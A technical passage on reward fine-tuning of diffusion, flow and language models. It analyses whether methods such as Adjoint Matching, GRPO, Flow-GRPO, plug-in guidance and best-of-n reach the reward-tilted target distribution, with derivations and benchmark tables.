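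Most of these methods regress a network on a random target whose average is correct. The target's spread doesn't change the expected gradient, but it makes each gradient estimate noisier. Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Fine-Tuning and Sampling with Diffusion and Flow Models*, compare this spread across methods, weighting errors at different times to correspond to a KL divergence between paths.

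Under this weighting, Adjoint Matching and novel score matching both have finite variance. Novel score matching combines the gradient of the target distribution's log-density with the noise added to each sample. Using only the gradient gives infinite variance near pure noise, and using only the noise, as standard diffusion training does, gives infinite variance at both ends of the process.

Standard diffusion training works because practitioners weight the times differently. The infinite variance is therefore a reason not to optimise the path divergence directly with those targets, but they need not be avoided altogether.

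For Adjoint Matching, the variance bound is proportional to the average squared gradient of the reward and to 1/β², so halving β quadruples the bound. The proof assumes that the base distribution has a single peak and falls away from it at least as fast as a certain Gaussian. Image models violate this assumption, but the three authors argue that similar behaviour should hold while a path stays near one peak. The score-matching methods need samples from p*. In practice people use samples from the current model instead, and no theorem guarantees that training then converges to p*.

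### Tests against a known target

The best test of these methods is a problem where the tilted distribution is known. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues ran such a test with a one-dimensional flow model. Fine-tuning with a memoryless noise schedule reproduced the tilted distribution, but fine-tuning with constant noise did not.

Potaptchik and colleagues ran a harder test on Lennard-Jones systems, a standard model of particles that attract each other at a distance and repel each other at close range. Physicists know the density of such a system up to a constant. The starting distribution was the same system at a high temperature, and the reward was the difference in energy. For 13 particles, the effective share of the final model's samples was 0.51, compared with 0.23 and 0.10 for two earlier methods and 1 for an exact sampler. The distance between the model's energies and the true ones was 0.88,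 and the next best method's was 1.99. With 55 particles, these distances were 26.4 and 28.1, a proportionally smaller lead, and the effective share required too much computation to calculate. This is good evidence that small tilts can get close to p* in a moderately large problem, though the starting point was not a pre-trained image or language model.

The results for Iterative Tilting are much weaker. Pachebat and colleagues tested it on two Gaussian clusters in the plane, with a reward that should move both clusters up by 2 without changing their shape. The squared error of the mean was 1.67, 2.20, 2.16 and 1.59 for 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps, compared with 0.004 for the base model before tilting. They nevertheless conclude that the method recovers the target at all four step counts. The tilted models had a negative log-likelihood between 6.3 and 7.2. A perfect result would score about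 3.3, the same as the base model, because the target is a shifted copy of the base distribution. More steps did not reliably help, as one would expect if each regression adds its own error.

Bergmeister and colleagues report that all their estimators recovered the tilted distribution in a two-dimensional example. But their own analysis of what the version without future control costs converges to implies that it can recover that distribution only approximately.

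### What image benchmarks measure

Nobody knows the true p* for a large image model, so researchers report rewards, other quality scores and sometimes diversity. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned their text-to-image flow model on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and gave each method about the same training time. The baselines included DPO, which learns from preferred and rejected images, as well as ReFL and DRaFT-1, which follow the reward gradient without a KL penalty. Training did not use HPS v2, another preference model. All the samples below come from the noiseless sampler.

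| Method | ClipScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 27.8 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Discrete adjoint, 1/β = 12,500 | 29.3 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Continuous adjoint, 1/β = 12,500 | 29.5 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/β = 12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint Matching matched or beat DRaFT-1 on quality and kept considerably more diversity. The last three rows share the same base model, reward, β and noise schedule, and therefore the same optimum, p*. Their diversity ranges from 37.2 to 53.4, so at most one of them can have reached p*. The comparison mainly shows how far each method gets toward p* in a given time.

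Potaptchik and colleagues compared their method, Tilt Matching, with Adjoint Matching on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At β = 1, Adjoint Matching raised ImageReward from 0.19 to 0.22 and Tilt Matching raised it to 0.45, although both had the same target. The exact gain from the base model (a = 0) to the target (a = 1) equals the reward's variance averaged over the tilts in between, so measuring that variance could show which method came closer to the target's mean reward. Potaptchik and colleagues say Tilt Matching has the advantage of needing no reward multiplier, but the multiplier is 1/β, so changing it changes the target. With a multiplier of 100, Adjoint Matching reached 0.79 with almost the same diversity as Tilt Matching (0.336 compared with 0.338).

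Shin and colleagues trained on PickScore, another preference model. Their method scored 23.16 after 16 GPU-hours, and Adjoint Matching scored 23.00 after 64. The constant C in their reference process does not affect the theoretical optimum, but the score was 22.53 at C = 0.501, 23.16 at C = 0.51 and 21.97 at C = 1, a sign that training was inexact. Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo found another sign on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Exact training would give the same distribution with or without sampling noise, but the noiseless sampler scored higher on ImageReward and the noisy one scored higher on ClipScore.

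Reinforce Adjoint Matching produced the most striking gains in reward. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised the share of pictures with the right objects in the right arrangement from 0.64 to 0.97. It matched the best score of Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method, in about a fiftieth of the training steps. When Bergmeister and colleagues trained the model to draw legible text, the text score rose from 0.56 to 0.97, while ImageReward on unrelated prompts fell from 0.82 to 0.44. They divide the rewards by their current standard deviation, which is equivalent to multiplying β by that standard deviation. As the rewards become more alike during training, the effective β falls, and the target moves further from the base model.

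## What policy-gradient training converges to instead

Most reward fine-tuning of language models uses policy gradients, as does much of it for image models. A policy-gradient method samples outputs from the current model, scores them, and raises the log-probability of those that score above a baseline. It needs neither the gradient of the reward nor an estimate of the value function. *Group Relative Policy Optimisation* (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that scores each output against others for the same prompt. *GIFT* (2025) states the usual view that reinforcement learning from human feedback, Direct Preference Optimization and GRPO all optimise the same penalised objective, whose optimum is the tilted distribution p*.

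Training can miss p* in three ways, and more computation helps only with the last. The algorithm may optimise a different objective from the one that p* maximises. Its updates may not follow the gradient of the stated objective. Or training may end before it reaches the optimum, perhaps without ever sampling some kind of output that p* favours.

### Training without a penalty

The simplest change to the objective is to set β to zero. DDPO (Black et al., 2023) maximises only the expected reward of a diffusion model's samples, while DPOK (Fan et al., 2023) adds a KL penalty at every denoising step. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) shows that both methods share one form of update, with the penalty as a separate term. Training on verifiable rewards often omits the penalty too. DAPO, an open recipe for reasoning models from 2025, drops it, and the generic GRPO recipe for flow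 models in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no KL term.

With pass-or-fail rewards, every mixture of passing outputs then scores 1, so the update rule determines where training ends. The earlier model has three outputs with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last two pass. If training follows the exact gradient, with one adjustable logit (unnormalised log-probability) per output, output 2 goes from twice as likely as output 3 at the start to 2.6 times as likely when 54% of outputs pass, and 14 times as likely when 99% pass. The more common success grows faster because the gradient on a passing output's logit is proportional to that output's probability. With further training, the ratio between the two grows without limit.

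The natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution, would keep the ratio at two. After a total step size τ, it would give exactly p_base(x) exp(τ r(x))/Z, the tilted distribution with β = 1/τ, so stopping early would have the same effect as the penalty. Ordinary training follows a different path, so a run without a penalty generally does not reach p* at any stopping point.

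Removing the penalty can also destabilise training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without its KL term collapsed under sparse rewards, with error rising during training. But that term penalised distance from the model that had generated the current samples, so the result provides little evidence about the value of staying near the base model.

### GRPO's stationary policy

For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of outputs from the current model and converts their rewards into standardised advantages,

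Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest. The original version also penalizes each sampled output by β(u − log u − 1), where u = p_base(x)/p(x).

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out which models this update leaves unchanged. They treat a complete output as a single choice, let p be any distribution, and ignore GRPO's clipping, which has no effect when steps are small enough.

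In a large group, the mean and standard deviation approach the current model's own values, μ and s, so A(x) = (r(x) − μ)/s. Increasing p(x) changes the reward term at the rate A(x). The penalty is an average over samples from a frozen copy of the model, and its rate of change is 1 − p_base(x)/p(x) when the copy and the model agree. At a stationary point, the net rate must be the same constant c for every output with positive probability:

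A(x) − β(1 − p_base(x)/p(x)) = c.

Multiplying by p(x) and summing over outputs gives c = 0, since the advantages average to zero and both distributions sum to one. Rearranging gives

p(x) = p_base(x) / (1 − A(x)/β).

This is a fixed-point equation, because A depends on p through μ and s. It differs from the tilted distribution for two separate reasons.

GRPO's penalty estimates the value of KL(p ‖ p_base), but it acts as the forward KL, KL(p_base ‖ p), which Vojnovic and Yun call "reverse". The derivative of KL(p_base ‖ p) with respect to p(x) is −p_base(x)/p(x), and the penalty's derivative differs only by a constant that has no effect.

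The other is the division by s, which is equivalent to a penalty strength of βs on the original rewards. For pass-or-fail rewards, s is 0.5 on a prompt with a 50% pass rate and 0.1 on one with a pass rate of 1% or 99%, so the penalty is five times weaker on the very hard and very easy prompts. Multiplying every reward by ten has no effect on GRPO but changes p* greatly. In groups of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 1.

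As in p*, outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the base model, and every output the base model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. But under the formula, no output can score β or more standard deviations above the mean. The formula also lowers the probability of poor outputs less sharply. At β = 1, an output three standard deviations below the mean keeps a quarter of its base probability, whereas multiplying by exp(A/β) would leave it with 5% before normalising.

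### The pass-or-fail case

Let p now be the probability of passing and p₀ the base model's pass rate. A passing output has advantage √((1 − p)/p), so the stationary condition becomes

p − √(p(1 − p))/β = p₀.

Squaring gives a quadratic, and its larger root is Vojnovic and Yun's closed form:

p = [ 2β²p₀ + 1 + √(1 + 4β²p₀(1 − p₀)) ] / [ 2(1 + β²) ].

With p₀ = 0.5 and β = 1, this is (2 + √2)/4 = 0.854. Substituting it back gives 0.854 − 0.354 = 0.5, as required. A sample from the tilted distribution passes with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731.

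| Base pass rate | GRPO, β = 1 | Tilt, β = 1 | GRPO, β = 0.25 | Tilt, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.3% | 94% | 5% |
| 10% | 59% | 23% | 95% | 86% |
| 50% | 85% | 73% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 96.1% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The largest differences are on the hardest prompts. If the base model ever passes, however rarely, GRPO's stationary pass rate is at least 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a widely used training library, this minimum is 99.8%, so the base model's estimate of how plausible the answers are hardly matters.

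Vojnovic and Yun describe two changes that together restore the tilt. One subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The other multiplies each penalty term by the ratio of new to old probability before differentiating, which turns the penalty into KL(p ‖ p_base). *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) already writes its penalty with such a ratio for each token. For an even base model and β = 1, the four combinations give these pass rates in large groups:

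| Penalty | Mean subtracted only | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p ‖ p_base) | 73% (the tilt) | 100% |
| KL(p_base ‖ p) | 71% | 85% (GRPO) |

Correcting the penalty alone makes the result worse. As the pass rate nears 100%, the standard deviation shrinks and the normalised reward term grows faster than the KL penalty. Even with both corrections, group size still has a small effect. Each output's reward is included in the mean that GRPO subtracts from it, which multiplies the reward term by 1 − 1/G. With groups of eight, training therefore targets the tilt for a β 8/7 of the nominal value.

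### Estimating the KL, and where to put the estimate

Training code can't sum over every possible text, so it estimates the KL from samples. John Schulman's 2020 note on the subject popularised three estimators. With u = p_base(x)/p(x) again, they are

k1 = −log u, k2 = ½(log u)², k3 = u − 1 − log u.

k1 and k3 are both unbiased estimators of KL(p ‖ p_base) when the samples come from p. GRPO uses k3 because it is never negative and usually has lower variance. But training depends on the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of the KL can still have the wrong gradient.

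The code can either subtract β times the KL estimate from the reward, treating the result as a fixed score that multiplies ∇log p, or add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. The correct gradient of KL(p ‖ p_base) is the average of −log u · ∇log p, which is what k1 gives in the reward. In the loss, k1 gives ∇log p, whose average is zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. Kezhao Liu, Renbiao Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward when the samples come from the current model. In the loss, k3 gives (1 − u)∇log p, whose average is the forward-KL gradient.

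*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) reports results from training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with four of these configurations. The middle column below treats each output as a single choice.

| Estimator | Average gradient of the penalty | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | KL(p ‖ p_base) | stable |
| k1 in loss | zero | unstable at several values of β |
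| k2 in loss | KL(p ‖ p_base) | not tested |
| k3 in loss | KL(p_base ‖ p) | stable |
| k3 in reward | KL(p ‖ p_base) − KL(p_base ‖ p) | partial or complete collapse |

The last row helps explain the collapse. Near the base model, the two divergences are almost equal, so the penalty nearly vanishes. Further away, the penalty can reverse direction. In the earlier model with outputs A and B at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, k3 in the reward pushes p back towards the base until B reaches about 73%, then pushes it away. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the high bias and variance of this gradient.

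k3 in the loss behaves reasonably near the base model, because 1 − u and −log u agree to first order when u is close to 1. They part company further out. If the trained model makes an output a thousand times likelier than the base did, −log u is 6.9 but 1 − u is only 0.999. k3 therefore does little to restrain an output that has become far too common.

Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward gave better accuracy. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on problems like the training set and 19% on physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the corresponding figures were 16% and 4%. This is decent evidence for preferring k1 in the reward, but it does not show that the resulting models were closer to p*. The two configurations have different optima at the same β, and lowering β improved accuracy in both, so part of the advantage could come from a weaker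 effective penalty.

The mismatch persists in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation differentiates the k3 estimate of the KL in the loss and recommends moving the KL into the reward instead. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) notes that many implementations of training from human feedback already make this change before computing advantages.

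In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against subtracting the KL penalty before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. They show that for pass-or-fail rewards, the division makes the reward term follow the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate. Subtracting the KL penalty first changes that implicit objective, and their training runs that did this collapsed.

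If the target is p*, subtracting the KL term before normalizing the rewards is correct in principle. At p = p*, the adjusted reward r(x) − β log(p(x)/p_base(x)) equals β log Z for every output, so all the advantages are zero. Elsewhere, in large groups, the update for a prompt is the correct gradient divided by the spread of the adjusted rewards, which is positive. But this spread goes to zero near p*, so dividing by it magnifies any remaining noise. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this problem.

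Yao and colleagues identify another omission that matters for text. Differentiating a penalty at each token accounts for that token's own departure from the base model, but not for its effect on later penalties. The correct gradient for a token includes the log-ratios of all the tokens after it. Their method adds the sum of these log-ratios to each token's advantage after normalisation. In their main large-model experiment, this improved the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts. The objective is still 2 arcsin √p minus the KL penalty, which is the top-right cell of the table of four combinations.

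The earlier question "What is 7 × 8?" shows the combined effect. The base model answers 56 with probability 0.20, and the tilt at β = 0.5 raises this to 0.65. GRPO's formula for complete answers gives 0.87. If the k3 penalty applies to each digit separately, as in most implementations, the stationary probability is 0.80.

### Flow-GRPO

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought GRPO to flow models. Since a noiseless sampler offers nothing to choose between once the starting noise is fixed, they train with a noisy one. With time running from noise at 0 to the finished picture at 1, the noise level is

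σ(t) = a √((1 − t)/t).

They found that a = 0.7 worked best. At a = 0.1, the model explored too little and the reward rose slowly. Much larger values degraded the images so badly that training failed.

The memoryless schedule has the same shape with a = √2, so Flow-GRPO injects about a quarter as much variance. In continuous time, any positive a would make the finished sample independent of the starting noise, because the total variance injected near t = 0 is infinite. But Flow-GRPO trains with ten steps, and the noise in the first step must be finite. If σ is held at its t = 0.1 value before then, the squared correlation between the starting noise and the finished sample is 0.21 in the earlier Gaussian model, so some bias from the starting noise remains.

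Sampling introduces a larger error. Training uses a noisy sampler, but users get pictures from a noiseless one with 40 steps, and the theorem of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues allows this switch only for a = √2. In the example with a standard Gaussian base and reward x, the tilted mean is 1/β. The exact optimal control for a = 0.7 gives this mean if sampling keeps the noise. Without the noise, the same velocity network gives a mean 2/(1 + a²/2) = 1.61 times as large.

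The penalty, by contrast, avoids the problem with k3. Each denoising step is a Gaussian with a known variance, so Liu and colleagues compute its KL exactly, and for two Gaussians of equal variance the KL is the same in both directions. In terms of the velocity v, the penalty for one step is

KL = ½ Δt (1 + a²/2)² ‖v − v_base‖² / σ(t)².

Because σ falls during generation, the same change in velocity incurs a penalty 81 times as large at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1. Training can therefore change a picture's layout with a smaller penalty than it would incur for changing the fine detail.

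Flow-GRPO also differentiates each step's penalty with the current state held fixed, which leaves out the effect on later penalties, as with tokens. If training could adjust the control freely at every state, it would settle at

u(x, t) = σ(t)/(βs) · ∇E_p[ r(X₁) | X_t = x ],

where s is again the spread of rewards in the group. The optimal control has the value function in place of the expected reward, and no s. The convergence theorems for the control problem therefore do not cover Flow-GRPO, even before anyone considers finite networks.

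GRPO reuses each batch for several updates and uses clipping to ignore further gains from a sample once the ratio of its new to its old probability has moved too far from 1 in the favoured direction. If every update uses fresh samples, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect, as Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*. Clipping limits how far the model moves from its previous version, but not how far it moves from the base model over many batches. Even if no batch raised a probability by more than 20%, 38 batches could raise it a thousandfold.

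Clipping the ratio also limits updates erratically in flow models. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou et al., 2026) shows that when an update changes one step by a KL of D, the log-ratio has mean −D and standard deviation √(2D). At D = 0.02 these are −0.02 and 0.2, so chance largely determines which samples are clipped. Because the mean is negative, clipping also restrains bad samples too much and good ones too little. *Flow-DPPO* replaces the ratio with the exact KL between the old and new steps. Its theorem guarantees that reward improves if updates are small enough, but does not address the reward-tilted distribution p*.

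Two further criticisms of Flow-GRPO concern noise. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that Flow-GRPO's discretised steps have more total noise than the flow model's schedule specifies, and that the excess grows with the square of the step length. Savani and colleagues observe that the training images look noisy, which degrades the scores of reward models trained on clean images.

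Savani and colleagues also object that every step gets credit for the final reward, including early mistakes that later steps repair. This makes the gradient noisier but does not bias it, because paths with a harmful mistake still score worse on average. Their alternative credits each step with its immediate gain in predicted reward. It learns faster but ignores how a step affects later gains, so it changes the objective.

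### Modes that training never samples

A method with the right objective and an unbiased gradient can still miss part of p*, because it learns only from its own samples. Suppose a base model gives an unusual but excellent kind of answer 0.1% of the time, and that answer's reward is high enough for p* to give it 50% probability. If training samples eight answers to the prompt on each of 100 visits, there is a 45% chance that this kind of answer never appears, assuming its probability stays at 0.1%. Updates on the other answers can make it rarer still.

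Nothing in the training signal need reveal the loss. Let S be the set of outputs that the model still produces, and suppose that within S it has learned exactly the right proportions, p(x) = p*(x)/p*(S). Then

r(x) − β log( p(x)/p_base(x) ) = β log Z + β log p*(S),

which is the same for every output in S. All the advantages are zero and training stops. The model's shortfall in the penalised objective is −β log p*(S), or 0.69β if it has lost half of p*, but the samples alone can't show this without a separate estimate of Z. If the missing outputs have a tiny probability instead of none, the exact gradient does point towards them, but training may take far too long to sample one.

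GRPO's forward KL is infinite for a model that drops a base output, but in practice the protection this gives also depends on sampling. Suppose an output with base probability 0.1 has fallen to one in a million. Its k3 coefficient in the loss is about −100,000, which would push strongly to restore it, but a run of 100,000 samples has a 90% chance of never drawing it. If it is drawn, the usual gradient clipping will remove most of that push.

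More noise or a higher sampling temperature makes rare outputs easier to find, and Liu and colleagues' results at a = 0.1 confirm that too little noise slows learning. However, they measured how the reward grew, not which modes the model missed. Trajectory balance can reuse samples from other models, which helps when those samples include the outputs the model missed.

### Does missing the target matter?

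A practitioner might argue that training doesn't need to converge to p*. If reward and quality both rise, a different stationary point may be just as good, and p* itself depends on β, which people choose by trial and error. Flow-GRPO's results support this argument. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score for drawing the right objects in the right arrangement from 0.63 to 0.95, and from 0.64 to 0.90 on object types absent from training. A model trained to draw two to four objects also improved at drawing five or six, from 0.13 to 0.48.

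The penalty helped even though its optimum was not p*. Without it, the arrangement score was also 0.95, but a measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, quality fell only to 4.01. Liu and colleagues add that the penalty did more than stopping training early would, since the model trained with it eventually matched the reward of the model trained without it and kept its image quality. When the reward was a model of human preferences, quality stayed high without the penalty, but the pictures for a given prompt became nearly identical.

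The reply is weaker where people rely on the theory of p*. A stated β does not determine how much a GRPO-trained model favours one answer over another, and the model is not guaranteed to have the highest reward possible at its divergence from the base model. A developer who reuses the same β on harder prompts may also get far more tilting than the formula for p* predicts.

Checking whether a trained language model p has reached the tilted distribution p* takes little compute. The adjusted reward r(x) − β log(p(x)/p_base(x)) is constant at p*, so its spread over many outputs for one prompt measures how far p is from p*. Plotting probability ratios against reward can also identify the cause, because log(p/p_base) is a straight line of slope 1/β under the tilt, whereas p_base/p is a straight line under GRPO's formula for complete outputs. The outputs should come from the base model and other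 sources as well as from the trained model, or the check will overlook modes that the trained model has lost.

With pass-or-fail rewards, Z = 1 − p₀ + p₀e^(1/β), where p₀ is the base model's pass rate. Subtracting the model's penalised score J(p) from β log Z gives β KL(p ‖ p*), which includes the contribution from any missing modes. Testing flow models requires known targets, such as Gaussian or particle systems, and a comparison of the noisy and noiseless samplers.

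These measurements would show how far a model is from p*, but not whether that distance does harm. Finding out would require people to compare two models blind, on quality and on range of outputs. The models would need the same reward and the same divergence from the base, with only one of them close to p*. The bound of Yang and colleagues allows such pairs to differ widely at small β. Shah and colleagues matched the nominal β rather than the reward and divergence, and Liu and colleagues compared runs with and without a penalty, so neither experiment settles the question.

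## Steering at sampling time and the computational cost of exact tilting

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A sampler can instead leave the weights alone and push each sample towards high reward while it forms, so a user can change the reward or β without training again. In principle this also reaches the tilted distribution p*. With the memoryless schedule, the h-transform gives a noiseless sampler for p*, where h(x, t) is again the base model's average of exp(r(X₁)/β) from state x at time t:

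dX_t/dt = v_t(X_t) + ((1 − t)/t) ∇ log h(X_t, t).

Nobody can compute h exactly for a real image model, so practical samplers use plug-in guidance, which estimates h at each step. They predict k finished samples from the current state, average their exponentiated rewards, and follow the gradient of the logarithm of that average. Each prediction requires more runs of the network, so k is usually small and often 1.

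### What one guess gets wrong

With a single guess, log exp(r/β) reduces to r/β, so the push averaged over many small steps is the gradient of the expected reward divided by β. The correct push uses the soft value, which accounts for steering at later steps. For a reward with a peak, one-guess guidance pushes too hard because the soft value falls more gently with distance from the peak than the expected reward does, since later steering can greatly increase the reward of a distant sample.

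Dandapanthula and Boffi worked out how much too hard in the Gaussian example they used for the starting-noise bias, with base variance s² and reward −‖x − a‖². With c = s²/β, the exact tilt multiplies the variance by 1/(1 + 2c) and moves the mean a fraction 2c/(1 + 2c) of the way to a. One-guess guidance multiplies the variance by exp(−2c) and moves the mean by the fraction

√(πc) · e^(−c) · erfi(√c),

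where erfi(z) = (2/√π) ∫₀^z exp(u²) du. This fraction passes 1 at c ≈ 0.854, after which the mean overshoots the reward's peak. With a standard Gaussian base, a = 2 and β = 1, so that c = 1, the results are:

| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 |
| Exact tilt | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Guidance, one random guess | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| Guidance, one deterministic guess | 1.91 | 0.002 |

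The last row shows flow map reward guidance, which follows the noiseless sampler to its endpoint instead of sampling a random one. It never overshoots the peak, but it removes nearly all the variety in the samples.

In this example, one-guess guidance reaches an average reward of −0.16 at a KL divergence of 2.88 from the base model. A true tilt with a smaller β would reach the same reward at a divergence of 2.24, so one-guess guidance is not just a stronger tilt.

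Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, from the same starting noise, k guesses can move a finished sample by at most a constant times √(log k) from where one guess would put it. Going from 8 guesses to 1,000 less than doubles that limit. They conclude that correcting the bias takes exponentially many guesses. This is fair for samples that need a large correction, but the theorem does not rule out making small corrections with few guesses.

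The direction of the error depends on the reward's curvature. On a Gaussian base, a single guess gives exactly the right push for a linear reward and too weak a push for a reward that curves upwards. The push overshoots when the reward has a peak, as many useful rewards do.

Ways of estimating the value that take less compute can have the same bias. The common Tweedie approximation scores the average of all possible endings instead of sampling one. In the Gaussian example, this gives exactly the same push as a random guess. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) proposes joining the early layers of a diffusion model to the later layers of a reward model, so that the combined network predicts the value directly from a noisy state. One such network took about ten GPU-hours to adapt and made one existing guidance method 3.7 times as fast. But its training target is the expected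 reward, because the soft value made training less stable. Even a perfectly trained version would therefore overshoot in the table above, though with less noise.

### Reward damping

The exact push in the Gaussian example differs from the one-guess push only by a factor that changes over time. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore propose to replace the constant strength λ = 1/β with

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ s_t²), where s_t² = s²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²s²).

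Here s_t² is the variance of the finished sample given the state at time t. The formula is equivalent to replacing β with β + 2s_t², so guidance is weak while the outcome is uncertain and reaches full strength at the end. With s = 1 and β = 1, the strength is a third of its nominal value at t = 0, half at t = 0.5 and 98% at t = 0.9.

Damping requires no extra computation, and it recovers the exact tilt when the base is a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and the reward is quadratic. For other models, s is a setting to tune.

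Weaker constant guidance cannot match both the mean and the variance, although it comes fairly close here. With β = 2.25, it gives the correct mean of 1.33 but a variance of 0.41 instead of 0.33. Using less noise than the memoryless schedule also counteracts the overshoot, because the bias from the starting noise is in the opposite direction, but the two errors do not cancel exactly.

### Choosing between distant modes

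Damping corrects the shape of a single cluster but not the share of outputs that guidance puts in each cluster. Suppose the base model has two equally likely clusters, left and right, and every output on the left has a reward R lower than those on the right. The exact tilt puts a share 1/(1 + e^(−R/β)) of outputs on the right. Plug-in guidance leaves the split at 50% for any finite number of guesses, because the reward is constant on each side, so its gradient there is zero.

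Running the guided sampler n times and keeping the output with the highest reward raises the share of outputs on the right to 1 − 2^(−n). In a simulation with R/β = 5, where the exact tilted distribution has 99.3% on the right, single guided runs gave 50.2%, and the best of 2, 4 and 8 runs gave 74.0%, 93.1% and 99.6%.

A perfectly flat reward is an extreme case, and guidance did move samples to the right when the reward was smooth and centred near the right-hand cluster. But the difficulty extends beyond the theorem, because guesses made from a half-finished sample usually land in the cluster it is already moving toward. A distant cluster then contributes almost nothing to the estimate, however high its reward, whereas the exact h gives it exponentially large weight.

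Particle methods do not need the reward's gradient. Feynman–Kac steering, for instance, runs many samples in parallel and, at each step, duplicates those whose estimated value has risen and drops others. It can shift samples between clusters even where the reward is flat, as long as some samples are heading for each cluster.

Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested guidance on a flat checkerboard of 18 filled squares, with a reward that peaks near the middle and β = 0.1. They used rejection sampling to draw exact samples from p* for comparison. The spread below is the sum of the variances in the two directions, as they report it.

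| Method | Mean reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| One guess | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Eight guesses | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| One guess, best of 2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| One guess, best of 4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| One guess, damped, best of 4 | 0.920 | 0.429 |

In this example, guidance alone leaves the mean reward too low because many samples stay in distant squares, while choosing the best of 4 undamped samples makes it too high. Damping with best-of-4 comes close to the tilt on both measures, but best-of-2 without damping matches the mean reward slightly better and takes half as many samples. Picking the right combination required knowing the exact answer, and two distributions can agree on both measures and still differ.

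### Guidance on FLUX.1

The same team guided FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model. One reward was the brightness of a circle in the top-right corner compared with the rest of the picture. With this reward, undamped guidance removed the welder from a picture of a welder. With a reward for blueness, it turned a painter's candlelit room into a flat blue image without the painter or the candles, and it washed the orange out of a fox's fur. Damped guidance kept the welder, the painter and the candlelight, and it turned the fox's sweater blue while leaving the fox orange.

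The pictures are striking, but there were only four per setting, and some of the improvement could come from weaker guidance rather than from the schedule's shape. In the welder example, both runs had a nominal strength of 100, but the damping formula cut the damped run's strength to 33 at the start and 34 halfway through, while the weakest undamped run had a strength of 50. The sampler also rescaled every gradient to the same length, which the Gaussian theory does not cover.

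Dandapanthula and Boffi show that an estimation error can produce the symptoms seen in such pictures, even with a simple reward and a Gaussian base. People usually attribute these symptoms to a bad reward or too much optimisation. The picture without a welder came from a sampler that fails to tilt correctly, so it is not evidence of what p* contains. Nobody knows how often exact samples from p* would keep the welder.

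A test of choosing between modes took its reward from a vision-language model, which was asked whether a diner's neon sign clearly read "ECLIPSE". The table gives the average probability the model assigned to "yes" over 20 pictures per method.

| Method | One sample | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.904 |
| One guess | 0.626 | 0.901 |
| Eight guesses | 0.776 | 0.910 |
| One guess, damped | 0.826 | 0.914 |

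One-guess guidance lowered the score it was supposed to raise, so "over-optimisation" describes this failure poorly. When the best of 16 pictures is kept, the four methods score within each other's margins of error. Nearly all of the improvement came from selection, which worked just as well on pictures made without guidance.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n needs only a sampler and a way to score finished outputs. As in training on the best of M samples, only the ranking of rewards matters. If no two outputs tie, selection multiplies the base probability of x by n · F(r(x))^(n−1), where F(r(x)) is again the share of base outputs with a lower reward than x. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares this factor with the exponential factor of p*.

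The KL divergence from the base model follows from the factor. Under the base model, u = F(r(x)) is uniform between 0 and 1, and selection changes its density to n·u^(n−1). Therefore

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) [ log n + (n − 1) log u ] du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

When rewards are Gaussian under the base model, best-of-n comes close to the reward–KL frontier. The gains below are in standard deviations of the base model's reward.

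| n | KL from base | Gain from best-of-n | Largest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |

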